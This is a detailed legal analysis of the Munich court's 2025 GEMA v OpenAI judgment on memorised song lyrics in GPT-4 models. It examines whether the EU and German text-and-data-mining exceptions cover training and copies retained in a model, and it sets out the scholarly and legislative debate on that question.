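# Why the text-and-data-mining exception failed OpenAI in the Munich GEMA lyrics case

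## The case and the copyright rules it turned on

GEMA v OpenAI is a German copyright case about song lyrics inside language models. On 11 November 2025 the 42nd Civil Chamber of the Munich Regional Court I (the Munich court) held that two OpenAI companies had infringed the copyright in the lyrics of nine German songs. Their models GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of the lyrics, and the chatbot ChatGPT, which runs on those models, repeated the lyrics in whole or in part in answer to simple questions.

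OpenAI relied on the copyright exception for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of digital text and data to obtain information such as patterns, trends and correlations. A copyright exception is a statutory rule that allows a use of a protected work without the rightsholder's permission, and a developer who can rely on this one also pays nothing. The Munich court accepted that the exception applies to AI training in principle, but refused to extend it to lyrics that stayed in the finished models. The judgment (case 42 O 14139/24) is not final, and an appeal is before the Higher Regional Court Munich (case 6 U 3662/25 e).

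### The parties and the songs

GEMA is a German collecting society that manages rights handed to it by composers, lyricists and music publishers. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) (LG stands for Landgericht, a regional court), describes two defendants from the same American group. One has its seat in Ireland and has offered ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area since 14 December 2023. The other has its seat in the United States, ran the service from its launch on 30 November 2022 until the Irish company took over, and offers the mobile app. The court applied German law because GEMA sought protection in Germany.

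The nine lyrics are "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "36 Grad" by Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate and Ulf Leo Sommer, "Bochum" and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer, "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey, "Junge" by Jan Vetter, and three songs by Rolf Zuckowski: "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist". Most Germans could sing a line or two from several of them, which matters for the technical side of the case.

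In late 2024 GEMA signed special agreements with the lyricists and publishers. The lyricists gave it the exclusive right to use these texts in AI models and systems, and also authorised it to sue over their personal rights. GEMA's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal warning on 6 November 2024, and the court heard the parties on 29 September 2025. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025 and presented GPT-5 on 7 August, so the ruling concerns models that were no longer its latest by the time of the hearing.

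### How GEMA obtained the outputs

GEMA's lawyers used simple questions to ask for the lyrics. Translated from German, these were "What is the text of [title]", "Who wrote the text" and "What is the chorus of [title]". Where needed, they then asked for the first and second verse. They filed a screenshot of one chat for each song.

The lawyers put these questions to ChatGPT running on GPT-4 and to custom agents running on GPT-4o, under several accounts. A custom agent is a version of the chatbot that a paying user sets up with standing instructions. The lawyers' instructions described the agent as a lyrics expert that knew every lyric artists had written and could reproduce them correctly and in full. OpenAI later objected that this set-up, together with repeated attempts, had provoked the outputs.

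None of these chats used online search, and the lawyers had expressly switched it off in the custom agents. With web access, the chatbot could have copied the lyrics from a web page, and the test would have shown very little. Because there was no search and the questions gave only a song title, the lyrics had to come from the model.

GEMA ran a second series of chats as further evidence. In some of them, it asked for a song's guitar chords and then, if the reply contained only chords, asked for the lyrics too.

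What came back was uneven. LG München I recorded that ChatGPT gave out all nine lyrics in altered versions. For "Atemlos", "Bochum", "Junge", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist", the outputs took over such large parts that the judges had no doubt about recognising the originals. The other four were patchier:

- "36 Grad": the 25-word chorus came back word for word. Asked next for the first verse, ChatGPT made one up.
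- "Männer": the four opening lines, 15 words in all, were exact, and invented text surrounded them.
- "Über den Wolken": the first verse and the chorus were exact, again with invented text alongside.
- "Es schneit": the chorus was right apart from punctuation and small variations in the spelling of one word, but the verses were invented.

### What the parties agreed on

Both sides agreed on the most important fact in the case, that the nine lyrics were in the data on which OpenAI had trained its models. They also agreed that some of this data came from publicly accessible web pages that crawlers (programs that visit and save pages automatically) had collected, and that a model will, at least in individual cases, answer a suitable prompt with text that partly matches its training data.

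The parties disagreed on whether using the lyrics for training amounted to "copying", according to *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular training text and that their parameters reflect only the relationships between words learned from the data as a whole.

The parties also disputed whether the lyrics were online with the rightsholders' consent. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, writes that the lyrics were not freely available online, or at least not with that consent, but in the judgment this is GEMA's assertion. OpenAI asserted that rightsholders had agreed to the publication of all nine texts on the open web, and the court did not need to settle the point.

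### Training, memorisation and regurgitation

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before training, software splits the text into tokens and gives each distinct token a whole number. The model turns each number into a vector, a list of values that captures the token's meaning by its position relative to other tokens. It then passes the vectors through layers of artificial neurons. Each connection between neurons has a weight that determines how strongly a signal passes along it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are these weights and some other numbers.

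In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Through many such adjustments over a vast amount of text, the model learns grammar, facts and style. In a later stage, the developer trains the model on sample prompts paired with ideal answers, and on human reviewers' preferences among several answers to the same prompt.

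The finished model produces text in much the same way. For each possible next token *i* it computes a raw score, the logit *z_i*. A formula called the softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent:

*p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)*

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls variety. As *T* approaches zero, the system always picks the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be picked. The system picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

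In most sentences, many continuations are plausible, so the probability is spread among them. For some passages, though, training sets the parameters so that one continuation is by far the most probable at every step. GEMA argued that the probabilities in memorised passages are often close to 100 per cent. If the right token has a probability of 99 per cent at each of fifty steps, the model will reproduce the whole passage exactly about three times in five (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). If the probability is 50 per cent at each step, which is already high for ordinary prose, the chance falls below one in a quadrillion (0.5^50 ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁶).

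A model has memorised a training text when its parameters hold the text in a form that can be reproduced. Regurgitation is output that repeats memorised text. Researchers suspect that the main cause of memorisation is repetition, since a text that appears on many websites turns up many times in the training data. A famous chorus is therefore a very strong candidate for memorisation. LG München I also noted that researchers had not yet found a way to fully prevent models from outputting memorised text.

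The parties disputed the difference between memorisation and regurgitation because it matters legally. GEMA used memorisation for a fact about the model that holds whether or not anyone types a prompt. OpenAI replied that researchers use the word only for a model's ability to generate matching text in response to certain inputs, which amounts to regurgitation. If GEMA is right, the model can contain a copy before anyone uses it, whereas on OpenAI's account the model only sometimes produces a familiar text when prompted. In the same dispute, OpenAI called the invented verses hallucinations (false or made-up output) and said that nearly all of GEMA's examples were of this kind. GEMA blamed the randomness in the choice of tokens and maintained that the model itself held the lyrics complete and unaltered.

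The Munich court split the process into three phases to identify where copying might occur. Phase 1 is preparing the training data, Phase 2 is training the model, and Phase 3 is using the trained model through prompts and outputs.

### The reproduction right

Copyright gives authors control over certain acts. The one that matters most here is reproduction, which means copying a work in whole or in part. Article 2 (*Reproduction right*) of the EU's 2001 InfoSoc Directive requires member states to give authors an exclusive right over copies made "by any means and in any form", whether the copies are direct or indirect and however long they last.

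Germany's version is Section 16 of its Copyright Act. The official English translation, the German Federal Ministry of Justice's *Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1965), defines it as the right to produce copies of a work, temporary or permanent, by any procedure and in any quantity. The Munich court applied a test from Germany's highest civil court, under which a copy is any physical fixation of a work that is suited to making the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. "Indirectly" covers copies that people can perceive only with a device, such as a song on a memory card.

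This right is broad. Courts have held that digitising a printed work, saving a work as a compressed MP3 file and making a thumbnail of an image all count as reproduction. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which gives binding interpretations of EU copyright law, has extended the right to fragments of a work held briefly in a satellite decoder's memory. Anyone who downloads web pages to build a training set therefore makes millions of reproductions, and needs permission or an exception for each one.

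### The general mining exception

Older EU law already allowed temporary copies that form part of a technical process, but text and data miners could not be sure that their copies met all the conditions. To remove that uncertainty and encourage innovation in the private sector too, EU lawmakers created a general mining exception in Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019). Germany implemented it in Section 44b of its Copyright Act. Anyone who meets the exception's conditions may use it, including a company that mines for profit.

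Section 44b(1) defines text and data mining as the "automated analysis of individual or several digital or digitised works" to gather information, particularly on patterns, trends and correlations. Copyright does not protect mere facts or data, and analysing them needs no permission. The exception exists because software generally has to copy a work before it can analyse it, for example when it converts files into a uniform format. Section 44b permits only that copying. It gives no right to make a work available to the public, whereas the German exception for quotations, for example, expressly does.

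The miner must have had **lawful access** to the work. The directive's recitals, the numbered statements of reasons that precede its articles, include works "made available to the public online" as a possible case of lawful access. An ordinary open web page can therefore qualify.

Article 4(1), reprinted in IPPT's *Article 4*, covers reproductions "for the purposes of text and data mining", and the German version permits them "in order to carry out" mining. The case depended on this wording. A copy of a web page in a training set plainly serves the analysis that follows. It is much harder to argue that a lyric that remains in the model's parameters afterwards serves any analysis, and the Munich court held that it does not.

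Article 4(2) lets the miner keep copies for as long as mining requires. The German legislature turned this permission into a duty in Section 44b(2), which requires the miner to delete copies once they are no longer needed for mining. Both rules treat the copies as temporary, which is hard to reconcile with a text that nobody can easily remove from a trained model.

A rightsholder can opt out with a reservation of rights, a declaration that a work may not be mined under this exception. Under the German Act, a reservation for an online work is effective only if it is "in a machine-readable format". The European Union gave metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples of suitable means. For works that are not online, it also accepted contracts and unilateral declarations. GEMA said it had made such a reservation for its whole repertoire, but OpenAI disputed that the reservation was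 valid.

Rightsholders receive no payment under the general mining exception. Under Recital 17, member states should not provide compensation for either of the directive's mining exceptions, because the harm to rightsholders would be minimal. The reason given for this is that the exception "is limited to entities carrying out scientific research", which is true only of the research mining exception. For commercial mining, the main safeguard is the opt-out. Under Recital 6, no exception in the directive may conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests.

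### The research mining exception

Article 3 of the directive and Section 60d of the German Act contain a separate rule for scientific research. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The new copyright directive text and data mining articles 3 and 4* (2019), the general exception is open to a much broader class of users than the research rule but is considerably narrower in scope.

Researchers get better terms. They may keep their copies, with suitable security, for as long as they need them for their research or to check its results. Rightsholders cannot remove this permission by contract, which *Articles 3-4*, a guide by White and Bogataj Jančič for libraries and public-interest groups, treats as part of the main difference between the two rules. Authors receive no payment for this mining.

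In exchange, the exception covers only a small group of users. Universities, research institutes and other bodies that conduct scientific research qualify if they pursue non-commercial purposes, reinvest all their profits in research, or act in the public interest under a state-approved mandate. Libraries, museums and archives also qualify, as do individual researchers with non-commercial aims. A research body does not qualify if a private company has a certain degree of influence over it and gets preferential access to its findings.

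OpenAI argued that its parent organisation is a non-profit that conducts scientific research, and that the whole group, including its commercial subsidiaries, therefore counts as a research organisation. The Munich court rejected this argument in one paragraph. It held that a body with commercial purposes qualifies only if it reinvests all its profits in research or has a state-recognised mandate in the public interest, and the defendants had not claimed to meet either condition. OpenAI's text-and-data-mining defence therefore rested on Section 44b.

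### The result

GEMA won on its two main claims. The court found that the models themselves contained unlawful reproductions of the nine lyrics, and that the outputs infringed copyright again by copying the lyrics and making them available to the public. It ordered the two companies to stop, to disclose the extent of the use and the revenue from it, and to pay damages. GEMA lost on a third claim, that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' general right of personality by naming them as the authors of garbled texts. For "36 Grad" and "Junge", the chatbot had credited the bands that perform the songs, so it had not misattributed anything to the lyricists. In the other cases, it had put the lyricists' names on altered versions of their own songs, whereas this right protects people from being named as the authors of someone else's work. The judges added that any harm affected only the lyricists'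 professional lives and was not serious enough to violate the right.

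## OpenAI's view: the exception covers every copy that training makes

OpenAI first argued that its models contain no copy of the lyrics. It also argued that if the court did find copies in the parameters, the mining exceptions covered them, because the copies had arisen in training and the exceptions permit training.

### The argument from purpose

According to LG München I's summary, OpenAI argued that EU lawmakers knew developers would use data in bulk to train AI models, and even introduced the mining exception for this reason. Recital 18 of the directive names the development of new applications or technologies among the purposes of mining. OpenAI concluded that the exception covers the training itself as well as the creation of the dataset, and therefore every copy that arises in training, including any that stays in the model.

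The argument depends mostly on its last step, which OpenAI's account of the technology supports. OpenAI told the court that nobody can yet make a trained model forget a particular text, so regurgitation cannot be ruled out completely. If so, training causes some memorisation whether the developer wants it or not. An exception that allowed training but not this unavoidable by-product would be of little use, because a developer could meet every condition in the statute and still infringe by unintentionally memorising a chorus.

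OpenAI also compared training to a person enjoying a work, which copyright does not restrict. Nobody needs permission to read a lyric, notice its rhyme scheme or learn it by heart. German law partly supports the comparison, since the Munich court held that automated analysis is not an act that copyright reserves to the author. But the comparison only explains why the analysis needs no permission. Copies made for the analysis still need permission or an exception, just as a photocopy of a book does when someone makes it in order to read the book.

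The general mining exception, Section 44b, lets a miner keep copies only for as long as mining requires. OpenAI argued that any copies in a model last no longer than the model is in operation. This is the weakest part of OpenAI's case, because it works only if running the finished chatbot also counts as mining. If training is the mining, it ended before anyone used the chatbot, but the copies remained. GEMA replied that Section 44b could not justify a permanent copy in any case.

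### What lawmakers knew in 2018

OpenAI relied mainly on the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), a policy paper published about a year before the EU adopted the directive. The paper partly supports OpenAI's view. The Commission wrote that AI "needs vast amounts of data to be developed" and that machine learning works by identifying patterns in data and applying them to new data. It urged companies to recognise the importance of re-using non-personal data, "including for AI training purposes". A footnote to the sentence on machine learning mentions the new copyright exception for text and data mining.

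The footnote helps OpenAI less than its position in the text suggests. It describes mining as an activity in which finding the pattern "is itself the goal of the activity". Its example is researchers who use software to go through large numbers of chemistry papers and extract facts that no single paper states. On this description, mining ends with the knowledge extracted, whereas machine learning goes on to use the pattern for something else. The footnote also concerns a different exception from the one OpenAI needed. The Commission's 2016 copyright proposal had a mining exception for research organisations only, and the general exception was added later, during the legislative negotiations.

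That later history is better evidence for OpenAI than the policy paper. In the spring of 2018 several groups told the EU institutions that AI depended on the mining rules:

- The technology trade association behind DIGITALEUROPE's *Enabling European leadership in Artificial Intelligence with better rules* (2018) made the connection in March, in a press release on "boosting AI policy through copyright".
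- An open letter, EARE's *Maximising the benefits of artificial intelligence through future proof rules*, argued that the quality of AI algorithms depends on large and diverse datasets. It pointed to the United States and Japan, where the law broadly allows mining, and asked for a broader exception.
- The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) welcomed the Commission's AI plans but warned that its "restrictive" mining exception could affect the development of AI.

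Lawmakers then adopted a broader exception. After such a campaign, it is hard to argue that they had never heard of the link with AI, although hearing the lobbyists' argument doesn't mean they accepted it. The policy paper disappointed some of these circles. *EU Commission Outlines Approach On Artificial Intelligence* (New, 2018) reported a complaint that the Commission had failed to recognise the "foundational role" of mining in AI. Seven years later, OpenAI cited the policy paper as proof that the link had been understood all along.

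The Munich court did not discuss the footnote. It agreed with OpenAI that EU lawmakers knew about the use of data for training. It added that the result would be the same if they had not, because under Recital 3 of the directive the rules should be fit for the future, and the Court of Justice interprets copyright exceptions without favouring one technology over another. The evidence for Germany is more direct, because the official reasons for Section 44b expressly mention machine learning as a basic technology for AI. The court disagreed with OpenAI only about the copies left in the model.

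GEMA also sued Suno, an American company whose software generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the Munich court found memorised songs in Suno's model too. According to Conventus Law, the court again relied on recital 18 and the German reference to machine learning to hold that the exception does not cover copies inside the model.

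Nothing in the evidence from 2018 suggests that lawmakers had memorisation in mind. The Commission illustrated deep learning with a program that learns from labelled pictures to recognise planes. Such a program outputs a label and does not reproduce the pictures it was trained on, so lawmakers who approved of "AI training" in this sense had little reason to ask what the model might retain.

### Who defends this reading

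The link between mining and machine learning predates OpenAI's defence. Margoni and Kretschmer (2021), in *A deeper look into the EU Text and Data Mining exceptions*, discussed the two together as critical technologies more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Since the ruling, a much more senior supporter has backed the idea that the exception covers training.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion in Like Company v Google, the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. An advocate general is an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges before they decide a case. A Hungarian operator of web portals had sued Google over the chatbot Gemini's use of the operator's articles. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), Szpunar considers that the mining exception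 generally permits the free use of protected works to train a large language model. He also concluded that the three-step test does not call for a different reading. This test includes the two limits in Recital 6, on normal exploitation and on prejudice to rightsholders, and adds that an exception may apply only in special cases.

OpenAI can cite this opinion on appeal, but only with some care. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the judges not to answer the questions on training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the claimant's articles and because he did not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the press publishers' right covers. He addressed the questions for completeness and warned that some of his views on them were provisional. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. The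 general rule, as the press release puts it, also supports the part of OpenAI's case that the Munich court had already accepted, that training can be mining.

Among commentators on the Munich ruling, Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, comes closest to OpenAI's position. Wyczik argues that developers meet the directive's definition of mining when they collect data from lawfully accessible sources and copy it while building an algorithm that estimates probabilities. In Wyczik's view, their aim is to generalise, and there are far better ways to store particular texts. Wyczik answers objections based on the three-step test by arguing that the test requires an economic assessment of each case and proof that the harm to the author is unreasonable. For memorised text, however, Wyczik relies on a separate exception for incidental inclusion rather than the mining exception.

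Others defend the broad reading as good policy. Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer organisation, told the EU that the exception is "far from being a loophole" and cited an Italian law of September 2025 as national confirmation that the exception applies to generative AI. Italy's view is relevant, but the Court of Justice decides what an EU directive means.

Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, makes the more substantial argument that copyright still applies to what a trained system generates, so training is not the only stage at which the law can protect authors and may not be the most effective one. The GEMA case partly supports this. The court found that the outputs infringed copyright in their own right, so GEMA would have won something even if the exception had covered the copies in the model. But OpenAI contested that claim too, arguing that the user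 who types the prompt makes the copy. If OpenAI had won on both points, the lyricists would have had no protection against it at either stage.

The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision in the Like Company case could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals supply AI as a service. It adds that this would not resolve the questions of creators' consent and fair distribution of revenue. These concerns justify caution about strict rules, but they do not establish that the exception covers a memorised lyric.

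### OpenAI as a research organisation

OpenAI had three further arguments in case the general mining exception failed. The most ambitious was that it qualified for the research mining exception. Rightsholders cannot opt out of research mining, so success would have made GEMA's reservation of rights irrelevant.

OpenAI argued that "non-commercial purposes" in Section 60d describes the organisation as a whole, and that it does not matter whether a particular act of mining is commercial. It also pointed out that the current wording, unlike an earlier version, does not exclude every organisation with some commercial purpose. On that reading, the subsidiaries' commercial aims did not rule out the exception. GEMA answered that a company that does research to develop and sell products is pursuing a commercial purpose, even if one looks at the parent.

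LG München I agreed with OpenAI that, since the law changed, making a profit no longer automatically rules an organisation out of section 60d. The defence failed because OpenAI had not claimed that it reinvested all its profits or had a public mandate. The court did not explain why the parent's non-profit status could not extend to the two subsidiaries, so OpenAI could argue that point on appeal. It would still have to show that a lyric retained in the model serves text and data mining, because section 60d permits copies only for that purpose.

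### The lyrics as incidental material

Section 57 of the German Act allows the copying of a work that is an insignificant accessory to the real subject of the copy, such as a painting that happens to hang in the background of a photograph. OpenAI argued that nine lyrics are incidental and dispensable beside an entire training dataset. Much of that data came from Common Crawl, a large free collection of web pages. OpenAI stressed that Common Crawl was meant to gather as much data as possible, with no particular focus on protected works.

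The court rejected this argument because Section 57 requires a main work to which the other work is an accessory. OpenAI had not explained why a training dataset should count as a work, and the purpose of collecting the data did not make it one.

Wyczik considers this a mistake and a possible main argument for the appeal. Section 57 is based on Article 5(3)(i) of the InfoSoc Directive, which refers to including a work in "other material". The German version has "Material" and the French has "produit" (product), so the directive does not seem to require that the larger thing be a work. Wyczik has a good point on the wording, but it may not save OpenAI, because the copies in dispute were in the models, while OpenAI compared the lyrics with the dataset. Wyczik avoids this problem by treating memorised text as a rare and unintended part of the model. Even then, it is odd to call a lyric background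 material when a user can get its chorus by asking for the song by name.

### Consent by putting lyrics online

OpenAI's last argument was that the rightsholders had consented. Germany's highest civil court held, in cases on image search thumbnails, that people who put a work online without restrictions consent to the uses customary in the circumstances. OpenAI argued that since 2018 these customary uses had included crawling web pages to develop large language models.

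GEMA replied that rightsholders could not expect a use they had never heard of, and that neither they nor the public knew about such models before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The court largely agreed. OpenAI had to prove that the lyrics were freely accessible, and GEMA had disputed this with screenshots showing reservations of rights on most of the websites OpenAI named. The judges held that, in any case, training was not a customary use that a rightsholder had to expect.

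This last finding is slightly at odds with the court's view that lawmakers already knew about AI training in 2018. In May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's release, GEMA had also changed its standard contract with rightsholders so that it could declare reservations against mining. It evidently expected some kind of mining, but preparing to object to a use is poor evidence of having consented to it.

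The court's reasoning was stronger on memorisation. OpenAI had called regurgitation a "rare bug" that it was working to fix, which makes it hard to describe as a customary use. The judges also distinguished training from thumbnails, because training can produce copies that rightsholders can no longer trace. Finally, they held that implied consent would undermine Section 44b, which allows copying only for mining. If implied consent applied, a developer could avoid that limit simply by pointing out that the text had been on the internet.

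## The opposite view: the exception does not cover the training of generative models

OpenAI's defence assumed that training a generative model, one that produces new text, images or music, is a form of text and data mining. GEMA doubted this, but the doubt takes up only one sentence in LG München I's summary of the pleadings. GEMA then argued more narrowly that even if the exception applies to training, it does not cover lyrics that stay in the model.

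Others have argued the broad point at length, above all Tim Dornis, a law professor in Hanover, and Sebastian Stober, a computer scientist in Magdeburg. Their *Copyright law & training of generative AI* (2024) concludes that no exception covers the training of generative models in any situation that matters in practice. If they are right, a developer needs permission for every protected text in the training data.

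heise online's *Copyright and AI training* reports that the German authors' alliance Initiative Urheberrecht commissioned the study. The alliance presented it at an event in the European Parliament in September 2024 and quoted Dornis as saying that "no exception applies under German and European copyright law" (Initiative Urheberrecht, 2024).

This is a minority view. According to Stieper's *Die Verwendung von Bibliotheksbeständen für das Training generativer KI*, the German government, regional courts in Hamburg and Munich, and most legal writers reject it. The article, the most detailed reply to this view, grew out of a legal opinion for the German Library Association, so both sides wrote for clients with a stake in the question.

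### Analysis and generation

The argument starts from the definition of data mining. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) quotes textbooks that describe it as finding interesting patterns in large collections of data and extracting useful knowledge from them. In music research, for example, people learn about music from mining software that recognises the chords in a recording, transcribes a melody or finds a song from a hummed tune.

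Generative training aims instead to make a model that can produce new material resembling its training data. It does this by adjusting the model until its probabilities approximate those of the data. Stober and Dornis add that nobody can directly use such a model to discover patterns or extract knowledge.

They draw the line by purpose, not technique. A Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical program that sorts items into categories, is technically a generative model, but they count it as analysis because it produces a label and no new work. They also accept that software for separating the voice from the instruments in a recording can count as mining even when it contains a generative model.

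If the exception depends on a model's purpose, it is harder to apply to GPT-4 than to a music generator. People use language models to write songs, but also to classify documents, summarise reports and extract names from contracts, and Stober and Dornis call some of these tasks mining.

### Meaning and expression

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the facts and ideas. Dornis and Stober distinguish a text's semantic information, roughly its meaning, from its syntactic information, which includes the elements of protected expression. Counting how many German pop songs mention the weather requires only the meaning, while training a model to predict the next word of a lyric also requires the lyricist's choice and order of words.

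Proponents of this view argue that the mining exception covers only the analysis of semantic information. Generative training also takes in the syntactic information comprehensively, which leaves a representation of the works in the model. They treat that representation as a copy in the legal sense.

Stieper replies that nothing in the statute limits mining to semantic information, and the wording supports this. The directive covers "any automated analytical technique" for generating information, which "includes but is not limited to patterns, trends and correlations". Established forms of text mining also depend on syntax. Literary scholars, for instance, compare sentence structures to find out who wrote an anonymous text. Dornis and Stober's reading would exclude this use from the exception too.

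*Why the training of Large Language Models falls within the scope*, by the German research data consortium Text+, goes further. It describes a language model as information about patterns and correlations between words, and argues that training therefore "corresponds perfectly" to the directive's definition of text and data mining.

Stieper is less certain that training meets the German definition, which requires gathering information *from* the works. A trained model uses its patterns to generate text rather than presenting them to anyone as findings. Stieper's solution relies on the German version of the directive, which more loosely covers techniques "with the help of which" people can obtain information. What users learn from the model's answers could then count. But on that reading, almost any software that processes text and produces something informative would also qualify.

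The Munich court agreed with Stieper about syntax. It held that mining for a language model evaluates abstract rules of syntax, common terms, relationships of meaning, and even features of expression such as word choice and repetition. The court considered all of this mere information, which a developer may transfer into a model's parameters.

Stieper accepts the same freedom only if the process does not reproduce the protected structure of the text. The two camps are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, since both would object to a model that retains a lyric. Dornis and Stober believe that generative training routinely reproduces the works it uses, whereas the Munich court looked for evidence that the models had retained the nine lyrics at issue.

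### What lawmakers foresaw in 2019

Dornis and Stober also argue from history that the lawmakers of 2019 designed the exception for analysing semantic information and did not foresee models that create works, or the economic disruption these would cause. The Commission's 2018 policy paper mentions a program for recognising planes, but nothing in it contradicts their view of generative models.

The Munich court held that what lawmakers foresaw did not matter, because the directive was meant to be fit for the future and exceptions should not favour one technology over another. It took the second point from *Austro-Mechana*, a 2022 judgment of the Court of Justice on private copies in cloud storage. That judgment also requires an exception to make new technologies possible while keeping a fair balance between rightsholders and users. The Munich court relied on the first requirement to bring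 AI training within the exception and, in keeping with the second, later refused to let the exception harm the lyricists' interests.

The German legislature's mention of machine learning, on which the judges also relied, is the clearest statement in the legislative record. But it does not necessarily cover generative models, because machine learning includes many programs that generate nothing. Text and data mining is also a term of EU law, which a national legislature cannot define for the rest of the Union, especially when the directive was already in force.

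Older German case law would have supported Dornis and Stober's argument better. Stieper recalls that in a 1955 case about a tape recorder, Germany's highest civil court determined the purpose of an exception only from the facts and law that lawmakers had before them, so new technology could not widen it. Under today's prevailing method, a statute is interpreted by the purpose it serves in present conditions, and the Federal Constitutional Court has said that judges must examine how existing law applies to new circumstances. So even if Dornis and Stober are right about what lawmakers imagined in 2019, their legal argument can still fail.

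Technology neutrality only partly answers their argument. It explains why a new method of analysing works can qualify as mining, but not why a program built to generate works should count as analysing them. The court relied on the breadth of the definition for the latter.

### Competition with human authors

Dornis and Stober also argue that even if the exception applied, generative training would fail the second step of the three-step test because it conflicts with the normal exploitation of the works. They expect AI output to displace much human work, especially in news, entertainment and everyday products. Rightsholders get no payment under the exception, so authors would be supplying their own competitors with free material.

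In 2025 the American judge Vince Chhabria gave this idea some support when he decided a case that book authors had brought against Meta over the training of its Llama models. Stober and Dornis report that Chhabria thought a model able to produce millions of competing works could dilute the market and weaken people's incentive to write. He also rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching children to write, which is similar to OpenAI's comparison with a person who enjoys a lyric. Meta still won, because the authors had offered no evidence of such harm. The case concerned fair use, a flexible American defence that has no equivalent in the EU directive.

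The copyright scholar Martin Senftleben rejects the market argument in *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training* on the Kluwer Copyright Blog. He argues that the three-step test protects the normal exploitation of "the work", meaning a particular work. A new song in the style of Herbert Grönemeyer may compete with his songs, but copyright does not protect a style. If the output copies protected lines, the rightsholder can sue over the output, as GEMA did.

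Senftleben also warns that this argument could hurt authors if it succeeds. An exception that conflicts with normal exploitation is not allowed, even if developers pay. Lawmakers could then no longer permit training in return for a compulsory fee to collecting societies, and authors without a licensing deal would receive nothing. Senftleben prefers to rely on the third step of the three-step test, under which the harm to rightsholders must not be unreasonable, because payment can reduce that harm to an acceptable level.

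The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025), a reply to Senftleben, objects to his description of the three-step test as an "additional rule". In its view, the directive merely restates what international law requires of every exception, and courts must apply the steps in order. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* also treats AI output that substitutes for the original works as relevant to the test.

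In the case of the nine lyrics, GEMA's chats showed a model repeating existing songs, so the Munich court did not have to decide whether competition from new ones can defeat the exception. Advocate General Szpunar saw no reason in the three-step test to read the exception more narrowly. He interpreted it by its text, context and purpose, the same grounds on which Dornis and Stober reach the opposite result. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that the Court of Justice often follows the opinions of its Advocates General.

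### The AI Act as evidence

The best evidence against Dornis and Stober is a later law, the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Kochetkov (2026) explains in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* that the policy must include a way to identify and respect reservations of rights under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive.

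Article 4(3) lets rightsholders opt out of the general mining exception. If training fell outside that exception, developers would need permission from the start and rightsholders would have nothing to opt out of. Stieper therefore concludes that the duty presupposes that the exception applies. Recital 105 also supports this reading. It states that training large generative models requires vast amounts of text and other data, and mentions mining techniques as a means of retrieving and analysing it.

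Dornis and Stober answer that the lawmakers of 2024 can hardly have had a clear intention to widen the 2019 exception retroactively, because too much had changed since then and there had been too little debate about how the technology works. In their later article, they add that the AI Act is mainly a law on product safety.

This is one of their weaker replies. A recital cannot amend an earlier directive, but lawmakers knew about ChatGPT by 2024, and they required the companies that build such models to respect the opt-out. That would be odd if they thought the exception irrelevant. Still, the AI Act does not establish that every copy made in training is lawful, because keeping a text in the finished model is different from retrieving and analysing it.

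The Hamburg regional court used the AI Act in this way in its 2024 LAION ruling, which concerned a dataset for training image generators. On appeal, however, the higher court expressly left open whether the exception covers AI training. The Munich court did not mention the AI Act in its reasons for applying the exception, so its conclusion does not depend on any reading of that later law.

In the European Parliament, critics of the exception have mostly called for new rules. Axel Voss, the member who hosted the presentation in 2024, welcomed the study as proof that mining does not cover generative training. In a June 2025 draft report quoted by Senftleben, he called the AI Act's reference to the directive "inadequate". The Parliament's *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), published that July, calls for harmonised opt-outs and fair licensing models, according to Kochetkov's summary. According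 to Chambers and Partners' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), Parliament followed with a resolution on 10 March 2026 that asked for a supplementary framework, and the Commission has begun reviewing EU copyright rules. These proposals may change the law, but they do not settle how a court should interpret the existing exception.

### Why OpenAI won the point and lost the case

OpenAI therefore won on the question that Dornis and Stober had raised. The Munich court cited their study only when it rejected OpenAI's argument from implied consent.

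The victory helped OpenAI little, because it concerned the copies made to prepare a training dataset, and GEMA had not sued over those copies. The judges accepted GEMA's narrower argument about the copies in the models.

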